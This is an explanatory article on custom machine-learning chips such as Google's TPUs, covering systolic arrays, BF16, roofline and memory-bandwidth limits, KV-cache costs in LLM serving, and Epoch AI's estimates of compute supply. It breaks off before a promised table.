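# Custom chips for machine learning, growing datasets, and the supply of computing power

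## What machine-learning chips do and how computing power is counted

Machine-learning chips are processors designed for the arithmetic of neural networks, which consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Google started work on one in 2013, after its engineers projected that the company's data centres would have to double if people used voice search for three minutes a day, with neural networks recognising the speech. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017) describe the resulting chip in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, and write that meeting this demand with ordinary processors would have been very expensive.

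Google had discussed special hardware since 2006 but decided against it, because the few programs that could have used it ran practically for free on the spare capacity of its data centres. That reasoning did not apply to a feature that needed a second set of data centres. The computation such a feature needs depends on how much people use it and how much arithmetic each use takes. Larger datasets raise the arithmetic per use because, as Jouppi and colleagues explain, they let developers build more accurate networks with more and larger layers. In speech recognition, neural networks cut the word error rate by 30%, the biggest gain in twenty years. Better accuracy presumably also raises use, since people dictate more when fewer words come out wrong.

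The paper gives neither the number of users nor the size of Google's fleet at the time, so nobody outside Google can check the projection. The projection led Google to aim for ten times the performance per dollar of a graphics processor. Fifteen months later, its own chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), was running in its data centres.

### A neural network layer as a matrix multiplication

A neural network is a stack of layers, and each layer turns one list of numbers into another. For each output number, the layer computes a weighted sum by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the products. It then passes the sum through a simple function such as max(0, x), which replaces a negative sum with zero.

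In this example, a layer has three inputs and two outputs. Output A has the weights 0.5, −1 and 2, and output B has the weights 1, 2 and −2. The table shows the calculation for two separate sets of inputs, which might stand for two snippets of sound.

| Inputs | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 3 | 0.5×2 − 1×1 + 2×3 = 6 | 1×2 + 2×1 − 2×3 = −2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0.5×1 − 1×0 + 2×1 = 2.5 | 1×1 + 2×0 − 2×1 = −1 |

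After applying max(0, x), the layer passes on 6 and 0 for the top row and 2.5 and 0 for the bottom row. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and the example multiplies a 2-by-3 matrix of inputs by a 3-by-2 matrix of weights to get a 2-by-2 matrix of outputs. This takes twelve multiplications, each followed by an addition to a running total. Engineers call each such pair a multiply-accumulate and usually count it as two operations, so the example takes 24 operations.

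Real layers do the same thing on a larger scale. One of the networks that Google ran on its first TPUs had 20 million weights in five layers and processed 200 sets of inputs at a time, so each pass took 4 billion multiply-accumulates. The four sums in the table don't depend on each other, and the order of the steps is the same for any inputs. A chip can therefore do many of the steps at once, and a designer can lay out circuits for exactly this pattern.

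The weights make up most of a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what it does. Google's test networks had between 5 million and 100 million weights. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters. Language models take in and produce text as tokens, which are often short words or parts of longer ones, and they have to do the multiplications for every token.

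Training sets the parameters. The network makes a prediction about an example from the dataset, and the training program measures the error and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made it smaller. The cycle repeats until the data or the budget runs out. Inference means running the finished model, with its parameters fixed, to transcribe a sentence or answer a question. A developer pays for a training run once, however many people later use the model, whereas the cost of inference grows with use. Google's problem in 2013 was inference, so it designed its chip for that and bought ordinary graphics processors for training.

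### Operations, rates and kinds of processor

In machine learning, "compute" can mean either the amount of arithmetic needed to train or run a model or the capacity to do it. The unit of amount is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Nvidia's H100, for example, has a peak rate of about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so at that rate it would perform roughly 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations in a day.

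A computer can store a number in 32 bits, or in 16 or 8 with less precision, and halving the bits roughly doubles how fast a chip can calculate. Common formats for AI have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, with little or no room to shrink further, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the hardware, data and money going into AI.

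A central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose processor in any computer, has relatively few, powerful cores. Each core follows its own sequence of instructions, and much of the chip is circuitry that fetches, reorders and prepares those instructions. The Intel server chip that Google compared with its TPU had 18 cores and a peak of 1.3 trillion FLOP/s.

A graphics processing unit (GPU) has many more arithmetic units than a CPU. These units are simpler and apply the same instruction to many numbers at once. Designers built GPUs this way because a screen has millions of pixels that need the same operations. Neural networks also repeat the same operations on many numbers. The Nvidia GPU in Google's comparison had a peak speed of 2.8 trillion FLOP/s per processor at the settings Google used.

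Custom chips are even more specialised than GPUs. The main component of the first TPU, for example, was a grid of 65,536 multiply-accumulate units. The terms "AI chip" and "accelerator" cover both GPUs and custom chips, which have become more similar technically because Nvidia now builds matrix-multiplication circuits into its GPUs. The remaining difference is mostly commercial. Nvidia sells its chips to any buyer export rules allow, while companies such as Google and Amazon have custom chips made primarily for their own data centres.

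### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

Specialised chips would have found it much harder to compete if general processors had kept getting faster as they did until the mid-2000s. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, put the interval at one year, and in 1975 he revised it to two. The law does not cover how much power the transistors draw.

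In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed that engineers who shrink a transistor in every dimension can also lower its voltage in proportion. A transistor's switching power is roughly C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance (the charge needed to raise the voltage by a given amount), V is the voltage and f is the number of times it switches per second. If each side shrinks to 0.7 of its old length, the transistor takes up about half the area, capacitance and voltage both fall to 0.7 of their old values, and the frequency can rise by a factor of 1.4. Power falls to 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.4 of its old value, or about half. Power per unit area therefore stays about the same, and the chip gets no hotter. For three decades, each generation of chips could hold twice as many transistors and run them faster on about the same power, and old programs sped up without anybody rewriting them.

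This stopped in the mid-2000s, when engineers could no longer lower the voltage much. A transistor is a switch, and one built for a very low voltage does not turn off fully, so current always leaks through it. With a constant voltage, the same calculation gives 0.7 × 1 × 1.4, or about the old power in half the area, which doubles the heat per square millimetre. Even at a constant frequency, the heat per square millimetre rises by 40% with each generation. Manufacturers held clock rates roughly level and used the extra transistors for more cores, but eventually a chip has too many transistors to run them all at full speed without overheating.

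Once heat is the limit, designers get more arithmetic out of a chip by using less energy on each operation. A general-purpose core spends much of its energy handling instructions and moving data. A designer who knows the work will be matrix multiplication can leave out much of the hardware for these tasks. In 2017, Jouppi and colleagues reported that many architects believed major improvements "must now come from domain-specific hardware". Transistors have also kept shrinking, and Epoch AI still lists their rising density among the main advances in AI chips, along with better architectures and lower precision.

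### The H100-equivalent

Epoch AI estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025, but the number of chips is a poor measure of compute because the chips differ so much in performance. *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI's public database built from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, therefore converts them all into H100-equivalents. For each type of chip, Epoch AI divides the peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024.

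Converting chip counts to H100-equivalents can change a comparison considerably. Epoch AI estimates that in the last quarter of 2023, Google added about 388,000 of its small TPU v5e chips and Nvidia sold about 422,000 chips of the H100 type, but the TPUs come to only 77,000 H100-equivalents.

The H100-equivalent measures a chip's peak arithmetic speed, and Epoch AI calls it an imperfect proxy for what chips do in practice. Its main weakness is that it leaves out memory. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Nvidia's H200 is an H100 with more and better memory, 141 gigabytes rather than 80. Each counts as one H100-equivalent, even though they can't hold the same models. A model with 100 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up 100 gigabytes, so it fits on one H200 but needs two H100s.

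The omission matters most for inference, which Epoch AI notes is often limited by how fast a chip can read its memory rather than how fast it can multiply. Writing for Epoch AI, Li (2026) proposed the Inference Performance Index in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. The index also accounts for memory and communication between chips. It estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when models work as agents, carrying out long tasks in many steps. Each request in the test case starts with 262,000 tokens already in memory and adds about 1,000 new ones, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a report by the Russian technology site ixbt.com. On this measure, one GB300, a recent Nvidia chip, equals eight H200s, a far bigger advantage than it has in peak arithmetic.

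The choice of measure also affects estimates of growth. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that world capacity for this kind of inference grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold for the same stock of chips. The index does not account for how mature the software is, and when Epoch AI checked it against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half of the calculated throughput. The H100-equivalent remains the usual unit and is good enough for comparing orders of magnitude, but it is less reliable for estimating how many users a fleet of chips can serve.

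### New chips and old ones, owners and users

The installed base is all the AI computing capacity in existence, and new capacity is what chip companies sell in a given period. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the installed base tripled, while new capacity was 2.7 times that of 2024. If a base triples in a year, two-thirds of it is less than a year old at the end, so Epoch AI can ignore the retirement of old chips without much error. The base also responds slowly when sales level off. If chip companies had sold as much capacity in 2026 as in 2025, the base would still have grown by two-thirds.

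These figures count chips delivered, some of which may not be installed yet. They are also rough, as most of Epoch AI's estimates have a 90% range whose upper end is about twice its lower end.

A chip's owner is often not its user. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Google owns a very large fleet, but its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, shares it with Google's other products and with cloud customers, including Anthropic. So the same TPU can appear under Google in a table of owners and under Anthropic in a table of users.

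The computing power a company uses is harder to estimate than the computing power it owns, because use depends on private decisions about allocation. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind used 1.6 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, with a range of 1.0 million to 2.5 million. The range is wide because outsiders do not know how Google divides its capacity. The estimate for OpenAI is 1.7 million, with a narrower range of about 1.3 million to 2.2 million, because OpenAI has disclosed how much electrical power its computing capacity draws.

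Anyone forecasting AI needs to estimate how fast usable compute can grow and who will have it. Usable compute means chips that are installed and powered, with enough memory for the work at hand. Custom chips affect both the growth of compute and who has it, because they change how much arithmetic a given amount of silicon and electricity can yield, and because few companies can design them.

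## Why a circuit built for matrix multiplication beats a general processor

A chip built for matrix multiplication can save much of the energy that a general-purpose core spends on handling instructions and moving data, because the calculation uses each number many times, in an order the designer knows in advance.

Multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiply-accumulates, because the product has n² entries and each entry is a sum of n products. The two matrices contain only 2n² numbers, and each number is used in n multiplications. If n is 256, a chip performs 16.8 million multiply-accumulates on 131,072 numbers, and it can use each number 256 times after reading it once. Adding the same two matrices takes only 65,536 additions and uses each number once, so faster adders would mostly sit idle waiting for data. Few algorithms do so much arithmetic on so little data, according to *How to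 Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*.

### The energy cost of an instruction

Dally (2023), Nvidia's chief scientist, gives an extreme case in *Hardware for Deep Learning*. An ARM A-15, a CPU core that reorders its instructions to reduce idle time, uses about 250 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule) per instruction. Adding two 16-bit whole numbers takes 0.032 pJ, so if the instruction is an addition, only about one part in 8,000 of the energy goes into adding.

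GPU cores are simpler than CPU cores. Dally estimates that a GPU core uses 30 pJ to fetch and decode an instruction and fetch the numbers it needs. It uses the same energy for these steps whether the instruction does one multiply-accumulate or dozens, so Nvidia has introduced instructions that do more and more multiply-accumulates at once.

| What one GPU instruction does | Energy for arithmetic | Overhead | Overhead as share of total |
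|---|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit multiply-accumulate | 1.5 pJ | 30 pJ | 95% |
| Four 16-bit multiply-accumulates | 6 pJ | 30 pJ | 83% |
| Multiplication of two small 16-bit matrices | 110 pJ | 30 pJ | 21% |
| Multiplication of two small 8-bit matrices | 160 pJ | 30 pJ | 16% |

An energy of 110 pJ is enough for about 70 multiply-accumulates at 1.5 pJ each. The total energy per multiply-accumulate therefore falls from 31.5 pJ with the simplest instruction to about 2 pJ with the 16-bit matrix instruction, although the arithmetic still takes 1.5 pJ.

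Reading data works the same way. In Dally's figures, reading a 32-bit word from a few megabytes of on-chip memory takes about 50 pJ, or 12.5 pJ for each of the four 8-bit numbers that fit in it. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes 0.2 pJ. If the chip uses the number once, the read takes about 60 times as much energy as the multiplication. If it uses the number 256 times, the read adds only 0.05 pJ to each multiplication.

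Most of these figures are for an old 45-nanometre manufacturing process, so the exact ratios will differ on a current chip. The case for reuse has probably grown stronger since. Jouppi (2024), the senior architect of the first TPU, says in the slide talk *ML* that arithmetic now takes about a third of the energy it took in 2014, while reading on-chip memory takes about the same amount as before.

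### A systolic array, cycle by cycle

A systolic array is a grid of small cells that pass numbers directly to their neighbours. Each cell has a multiplier, an adder and a few registers, each of which holds one number. Researchers proposed the design in the 1970s and named it after the heartbeat, because data moves through the grid in regular pulses. Mainstream computer architects then largely forgot it, as Jouppi (2025) recalls in *Architectures for the AI Era*.

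In the version Google chose, each cell holds one weight. On every clock cycle, the cell receives an input from the left and a running total from above. It multiplies the input by its weight and adds the product to the total. Then it passes the total down and the unchanged input to the right. *SPMW* (2026), a paper on programming such grids, describes the same cell.

The layer in the earlier example had three inputs and two outputs, so it needs a grid of three rows and two columns. The chip first loads the weights, one row per cycle in the scheme that *ArrayFlex* (2022) describes. Column A gets 0.5, −1 and 2 from top to bottom, and column B gets 1, 2 and −2. The two sets of inputs, (2, 1, 3) and (1, 0, 1), then stream in from the left, with each row starting one cycle after the row above it.

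In cycle 1, the input 2 enters the top cell of column A, which computes 0.5 × 2 = 1. In cycle 2, the middle cell receives this total from above and the input 1 from the left, and computes 1 − 1 × 1 = 0. In the same cycle, the input 2 moves to the top cell of column B, which computes 1 × 2 = 2, and the top cell of column A starts on the other set of inputs. In cycle 3, the bottom cell of column A adds 2 × 3 to the 0 from above, and the finished output, 6, leaves the grid. The table shows each cell's total in each cycle.

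| Cycle | A, top | A, middle | A, bottom | B, top | B, middle | B, bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | | | | |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | | 2 | | |
| 3 | | 0.5 | 6 | 1 | 4 | |
| 4 | | | 2.5 | | 1 | −2 |
| 5 | | | | | | −1 |

The "bottom" columns contain the four outputs from the earlier example: 6 and 2.5 for output A, and −2 and −1 for output B. The chip read each input from memory once and used it in both columns. With 256 columns, it would use each input 256 times. No cell needs an instruction or a memory address, because the staggered start makes every input meet the right total. Each cell connects only to its neighbours, so the wires are short, which also saves power. Jouppi estimates that a grid of 256 by 256 cells reuses each number more than 100 times and cuts the energy overhead per operation more than tenfold.

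The blank entries in the table are idle time. The small grid did 12 multiply-accumulates in five cycles, when its six cells could have done 30. A longer stream of inputs wastes a smaller share of the grid's time. For a square grid with N cells on each side and M sets of inputs, *SystolicAttention* (2025) gives a total of M + 3N − 1 cycles, including the time to load the weights and the staggering at both edges. A grid with 128 cells on each side is therefore busy 25% of the time with 128 sets of inputs and 91% of the time with 4,096. The first TPU hid some of the delay by keeping room in its grid for a second set of weights, which it loaded while still calculating with the current set.

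A larger grid is not always faster. One of Google's networks contained a 600-by-600 matrix of weights, which a 256-wide grid handles in nine pieces and 18 microseconds. Jouppi and colleagues calculated that a 512-wide grid would need only four pieces, but each would take four times as long, or 32 microseconds in total. Much of the larger grid would hold no useful weights. Google used 128-by-128 grids for the next several generations and has since returned to 256 by 256, according to Google Cloud's *TPU architecture*.

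### Narrower numbers and BF16

In long multiplication, you multiply every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so halving the number of digits in both cuts the work to about a quarter. Multiplier circuits follow the same rule, which is why shorter numbers save so much area and energy. In Dally's figures, multiplying two 8-bit whole numbers and adding the product to a 32-bit total takes 0.3 pJ. Doing the same with 32-bit floating-point numbers takes 4.6 pJ, about 15 times as much, and the circuits take up about 28 times the area.

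Eight-bit whole numbers are usually good enough for inference, and the first TPU used them. Developers must first convert the trained weights, a step called quantization, and the rounding can cause errors that are hard to find. Jouppi mentions one Google model whose release was delayed by months because of quantization problems.

Training is more sensitive to rounding because it changes the parameters in many tiny steps. It generally uses floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation. Some of the bits hold the number's digits (the fraction), and their count determines the precision, while the number of bits in the exponent determines the range. The table compares the standard 32-bit and 16-bit formats with BF16, a 16-bit format that Google developed for neural networks. The ranges and relative sizes come from WikiChip, an online reference work on processors.

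| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Approximate range | Relative size of multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 10⁻³⁸ to 3 × 10³⁸ | 576 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ to 65,504 | 121 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 10⁻³⁸ to 3 × 10³⁸ | 64 |

A multiplier's size is proportional to the square of the number of bits it multiplies, which is the number of fraction bits plus one for the leading 1 that the format does not store. BF16 has the same range as FP32, but its multiplier is about one-ninth the size of FP32's and about half the size of FP16's.

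BF16 is less precise than FP16. The next number after 1 is about 1.008 in BF16 and about 1.001 in FP16. Neural networks tolerate the lower precision well, but they do not tolerate a narrow range. If training produces a correction of 10⁻⁹, FP16 rounds it to zero and the network learns nothing from it, whereas BF16 stores it with two or three correct digits. Programmers who train in FP16 usually avoid this problem by scaling up the errors before calculating the corrections. Wang and Kanwar (2019), two Google employees, write in *BFloat16* that their format needs no such step and that in their experience it works as well as FP32.

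TPUs multiply in BF16 but keep the running totals in FP32. If a program kept adding 1 to a BF16 total, the total would stop increasing at 256, because the next number in the format is 258 and 257 rounds down to 256.

Google came across the format partly by accident. According to Jouppi, Google's software was already cutting 32-bit numbers down to their top 16 bits to save storage. The chip designers realised they could feed these shortened numbers straight into the multipliers, add up the products in FP32 and get the same results as the existing software. Developers could then move models between CPUs, GPUs and TPUs.

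### The first TPU and its measured speed

The first TPU had one systolic array of 256 by 256 cells, or 65,536 in total. Each cell could do one 8-bit multiply-accumulate per clock cycle, and the clock ran at 700 million cycles per second. A multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, so the chip could do 65,536 × 2 × 700 million, or about 92 trillion, operations per second.

The chip had only about a dozen instructions, which the server's CPU sent one by one. A single 12-byte instruction could multiply a batch of inputs by the weights in the grid. For a batch of 200, that meant 13 million multiply-accumulates, so the overhead of handling the instruction hardly mattered. Jouppi and colleagues left out a CPU's caches, branch prediction and instruction reordering. Control circuits took up 2% of the chip's area, compared with 30% for computation and 37% for on-chip data memory.

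To finish within 15 months, the team designed the TPU to plug into existing servers, much as a GPU does. They also saved time by leaving out circuits for skipping multiplications by zero and including few power-saving features. As a result, on one network the chip still drew 88% of its full power at a tenth of the load.

Google compared the TPU with an Intel Haswell CPU and an Nvidia K80 GPU from the same data centres. It used six networks from its own products, which represented 95% of its inference work. Two were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), made of layers like the one in the example. Two were LSTMs, which worked through sequences such as sentences step by step, and two were convolutional networks (CNNs), which applied the same weights to many small patches of an image. The table gives the speed per chip.

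| Network | K80 GPU relative to CPU | TPU relative to CPU | TPU relative to GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP0 | 2.5 | 41.0 | 16.7 |
| MLP1 | 0.3 | 18.5 | 60.0 |
| LSTM0 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 8.0 |
| LSTM1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| CNN0 | 1.6 | 40.3 | 25.4 |
| CNN1 | 2.7 | 71.0 | 26.3 |
| Average, weighted by use | 1.9 | 29.2 | 15.3 |

Jouppi and colleagues summarise this as 15 to 30 times faster, which are roughly the weighted averages against the GPU and the CPU respectively. The matching figures for performance per watt are 29 and 83, which they round to 30 to 80 times. These count only the power used by the accelerators. With the servers that house them included, the advantage is 16 times over the GPU and 34 times over the CPU.

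Results varied widely around the averages. LSTM1 ran no faster on the TPU than on the GPU, and slow memory limited the speed of four of the six networks.

The comparison also depended on a limit on response time. For MLP0, the developers required that 99% of requests finish within 7 milliseconds. Chips process requests in batches because each weight they read can then serve the whole batch, but a larger batch takes longer. To stay close to the limit, the GPU had to work in batches of 16, at only 37% of its best throughput. The TPU could process 200 requests at a time and reached 80%. Without the limit, the TPU would have had 7.7 times the GPU's throughput on this network, rather than 16.7 times. The limit was reasonable for Google, since people use a service less when it responds slowly, but it would make no sense for training or overnight jobs.

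The CPU was also at a disadvantage because it ran the networks in floating point, while the TPU used 8-bit whole numbers. Google had converted just one network to 8 bits on the CPU, which made it about 3.5 times as fast. If the others had gained as much, the TPU's advantage per watt over the CPU would have dropped from 41–83 times to 12–24 times.

The comparison also used an older GPU, the K80, whose design Nvidia had introduced in 2012, before it built circuits for matrix multiplication. Google left out the newer P40 because it was not available in early 2015. The P40's peak was 47 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about half that of the TPU, and it was rated at 250 watts, compared with the TPU's 75. By these figures, the TPU would have been about twice as fast as the P40 and six to seven times as fast per watt. Peak speed is a poor guide to performance under a strict time limit, and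 the P40 benefited from a newer manufacturing process. Even so, a large part of the TPU's fifteenfold lead probably came from comparing a chip designed for neural networks with one that was not.

Nearly everyone who wrote the paper worked on the TPU, and nobody outside Google could rerun Google's production networks. But the paper includes most of the figures readers need to adjust its headline claim downward, and the TPU still has a substantial advantage after every correction.

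### Tensor cores

Nvidia added a matrix-multiplication circuit, the tensor core, to its GPUs with the Volta generation in 2017. A tensor core multiplies two small matrices and adds the result to a third with one instruction. The previous generation had a peak of 21 trillion 16-bit operations per second at 300 watts, and Volta reached 125 trillion at the same power, according to *Deep Learning Hardware* (Dally, 2022). Modal, a cloud company, says in its *GPU Glossary* that tensor cores now provide about 100 times as many operations per second as the ordinary cores on the same GPU.

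Later generations moved more of the work out of the general-purpose parts of the GPU, as MLC's *The Evolution of Tensor Core Data Layouts*, part of a programming guide, describes. On the Ampere generation of 2020, a program had to spread the matrices over the registers of many threads, the separate streams of instructions that a GPU runs side by side. On Hopper, the generation of the H100, the tensor cores could read their inputs directly from a shared on-chip memory. The current Blackwell generation has a separate memory for the running totals, as the first TPU did below its grid. Instructions also handle larger matrices now. In an example from MLC's *Blackwell Tensor Core*, one instruction multiplies a 128-by-16 matrix by a 16-by-16 matrix, which takes 32,768 multiply-accumulates.

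Dally said in 2022 that "what works in an accelerator will ultimately become part of the GPU". He has an obvious interest in this claim, but the hardware so far supports it. *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026), which summarises a chapter of the textbook How To Scale Your Model, describes a modern GPU as a set of cores specialised for matrix multiplication and attached to fast memory. The textbook describes a TPU in almost the same words.

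The remaining difference between TPUs and GPUs is one of degree. A TPU has one or two large cores, while a large GPU has more than a hundred smaller ones. In a TPU core, one small control unit directs thousands of arithmetic units, which saves energy but makes it hard to run programs whose steps depend on the data. Each GPU thread can follow its own path through a program, although threads slow down when their paths diverge.

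The measured speeds of TPUs and GPUs are also much closer than in 2015. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, tested Google's Ironwood chip, the seventh TPU generation, against two models of Nvidia Blackwell GPU. When each user received 20 tokens per second, Ironwood processed 9,364 tokens per second per chip, compared with 8,903 for the B200 and 8,925 for the B300. At most other settings, Ironwood was no faster. SemiAnalysis attributes the TPU's appeal mainly to its lower cost per hour.

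### What training chips have in common

Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026) look back on five generations of chips in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*. They name six early decisions that lasted in TPUs and that other makers of training chips also adopted, in order of importance:

1. Systolic arrays for matrix multiplication.
2. Narrow floating-point formats that favour range over precision, such as BF16 and newer 8-bit and 4-bit formats.
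3. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips beside the processor, as the main memory.
4. Custom high-speed links that join many chips into one supercomputer.
5. On-chip memory that software controls directly. In a CPU, the hardware decides which data to keep close at hand.
6. Vector units, which apply one operation to a whole row of numbers, for calculations other than matrix multiplication.

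The ranking is Google's assessment of its own choices, and it applies only loosely to GPUs. Nvidia's GPUs have both hardware-managed caches and memory that software controls. They also have matrix multipliers, but the published description of how a tensor core works does not show whether numbers pass from cell to cell as they do in a systolic array. Chip designers still disagree about how many cores a chip should have, with numbers ranging from 2 to 1,472.

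The basic layout of Google's training chips has lasted since 2017, even though the neural networks they run have changed. When Google announced its first TPUs, sceptics expected such changes to make specialised chips outdated. In 2016, multilayer perceptrons made up 61% of the work on Google's TPUs. By 2026, 74% of the work on its training chips came from transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, which researchers only introduced in 2017. Ironwood, a later TPU, still has the same basic layout as the 2017 training chip because transformers also consist mostly of matrix multiplications.

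Google could easily have made its chip too specialised. Jouppi recalls in his 2024 talk that he once proposed a hardwired circuit for convolution, the operation at the heart of image recognition. It would have been more efficient than a general matrix multiplier, but the idea lasted only a day because the size and form of convolutions kept changing. Image recognition also shrank to a small part of the workload within a couple of years. Jouppi concludes that it was better to give up the last 10% to 20% of efficiency than to build a chip that would be obsolete after a year.

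## Why supplying data to the chip has become the harder problem

The first TPU could perform 92 trillion operations per second, but it reached only 12.3 trillion on MLP0, one of the multilayer perceptrons that made up most of Google's inference work. Jouppi and colleagues found from the chip's performance counters that its grid of multipliers was multiplying during 12.7% of clock cycles. The grid spent 54% of cycles waiting for weights to arrive from memory and another 16% shifting new weights into place.

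### The roofline model

A program's speed on a chip depends partly on the chip's memory bandwidth, the number of bytes it can read from memory per second. It also depends on the program's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs for each byte it reads. The roofline model combines them with the chip's peak arithmetic rate:

attainable speed = the smaller of (peak rate) and (bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

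On a graph of speed against arithmetic intensity, this limit rises in a straight line and then goes flat at the peak rate, like a roof. It goes flat at the balance point, which is the peak rate divided by the bandwidth. A program with an arithmetic intensity below that point leaves some of the chip's multipliers idle, however well the programmer writes it.

MLP0 processed 200 sets of inputs at a time, and each weight took up one byte, so the chip did 200 multiply-accumulates per byte of weights. Its memory delivered 34 gigabytes per second, which allows 6.8 trillion multiply-accumulates per second, or 13.6 trillion operations. The measured rate of 12.3 trillion operations per second is 90% of this limit. The table gives the same calculation for all six of Google's test networks.

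| Network | Multiply-accumulates per byte of weights | Roofline limit (trillion operations/s) | Measured (trillion operations/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP0 | 200 | 13.6 | 12.3 |
| MLP1 | 168 | 11.4 | 9.7 |
| LSTM0 | 64 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| LSTM1 | 96 | 6.5 | 2.8 |
| CNN0 | 2,888 | 92 | 86.0 |
| CNN1 | 1,750 | 92 | 14.1 |

CNN1 is far below its limit because four of its layers do only 32 multiply-accumulates per byte, well below the network's average. Loading those layers' weights took up about 35% of all cycles. Even when the grid was multiplying, about half of its cells held no useful weights.

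The first TPU needed about 1,350 multiply-accumulates per byte to reach its peak performance, while the CPU and GPU in Google's comparison needed 13 and 9. Jouppi and colleagues count each multiply-accumulate as one operation. By the usual count of two, the TPU's figure is about 2,700 operations per byte.

Google had not planned to leave so much of the chip's arithmetic capacity unused. Some people there had suggested in 2014 that developers would collect batches large enough to reach the chip's peak speed, but developers often preferred a fast response. Jouppi and colleagues also modelled a version of the chip with the GPU's type of memory, which had more than five times the bandwidth. On average it would have been 3.2 times as fast, for about 10% more chip area and 5% more power per server. Raising the clock rate by 50% instead would have had almost no effect on speed.

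### High-bandwidth memory and the balance point

Google switched to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for its next chip, TPU v2. Many short wires connect the memory stacks to the processor and carry data in parallel. TPU v2 had two stacks and could read 700 gigabytes per second, while Ironwood has eight newer stacks and can read 7,300.

Peak arithmetic rates grew faster than the bandwidth for supplying data. The figures below for both come from the 2026 review of TPU generations by Jouppi and colleagues, and the last column is the peak rate divided by the bandwidth.

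| Chip | Year | Peak BF16 rate (trillion operations/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Balance point (operations per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 | 2017 | 46 | 700 | 66 |
| TPU v3 | 2018 | 123 | 900 | 137 |
| TPU v4 | 2021 | 275 | 1,200 | 229 |
| TPU v5p | 2023 | 459 | 2,765 | 166 |
| Ironwood | 2025 | 2,307 | 7,300 | 316 |

Ironwood does arithmetic twice as fast with 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8) as with BF16, which puts its balance point at about 632 operations per byte. But an FP8 weight takes up half as much memory, one byte instead of two, so the chip can also read twice as many weights per second. In both formats, it therefore has to use each weight about 316 times per read to reach its peak speed.

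The balance point has not risen with every generation. It fell with TPU v5p, which had more than twice the bandwidth of TPU v4 but only 1.7 times the arithmetic capacity. Across the world's AI chips, total memory bandwidth is now growing 4.1-fold a year and arithmetic capacity 3.4-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). But the work has also changed, and text generation has a much lower arithmetic intensity than anything in Google's 2015 tests.

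### Generating text for one user

A language model handles a request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt. All the tokens are available from the start, so with a thousand-token prompt the chip can apply each weight to a thousand tokens, well above Ironwood's 316. In the second phase, called decode, the model produces its answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on the one before it, so the chip has to read the weights again for every token.

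If a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, has 100 billion parameters of one byte each and runs on one Ironwood chip for one user, the chip must read 100 gigabytes to produce each token. Its memory bandwidth of 7,300 gigabytes per second limits the user to about 73 tokens per second, and doubling the number of multipliers would not raise that limit. Each token takes 200 billion operations, so at 73 tokens per second the chip performs 14.6 trillion operations per second, about 0.3% of its FP8 peak of 4,614 trillion.

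Real systems fall short of these limits. Epoch AI fitted a similar calculation to 111 test runs on Nvidia hardware and got the best match by assuming that the chips reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and only 30% of their rated bandwidth. The 30% figure also accounts for the time chips spend communicating with each other.

### Serving many users, and what their conversations take up

The obvious remedy is to serve users in batches, as Google did on its first TPU. Counting only the memory traffic for the weights, each of 316 users would still get 73 tokens per second, and the chip would run at its full arithmetic speed, producing about 23,000 tokens per second in total.

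The memory that each conversation takes up prevents this. To produce a token, a transformer compares it with all the earlier tokens in the conversation, using lists of numbers called keys and values that every layer calculates for each token. The chip stores these lists in the KV cache to avoid recalculating them at each step. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, and each layer stores eight keys and eight values per token, each made up of 128 numbers. That makes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128, or about 164,000, numbers per token, which take up 0.33 megabytes at 16 bits each. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) gives totals of 1.3 gigabytes for a conversation of about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 gigabytes for one of 128,000.

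Suppose the 100-billion-parameter model has caches of this size. Ironwood's memory holds 206 gigabytes, which leaves 106 gigabytes for the conversations' caches after the weights are loaded. The table shows the maximum performance under the roofline model, counting only memory traffic.

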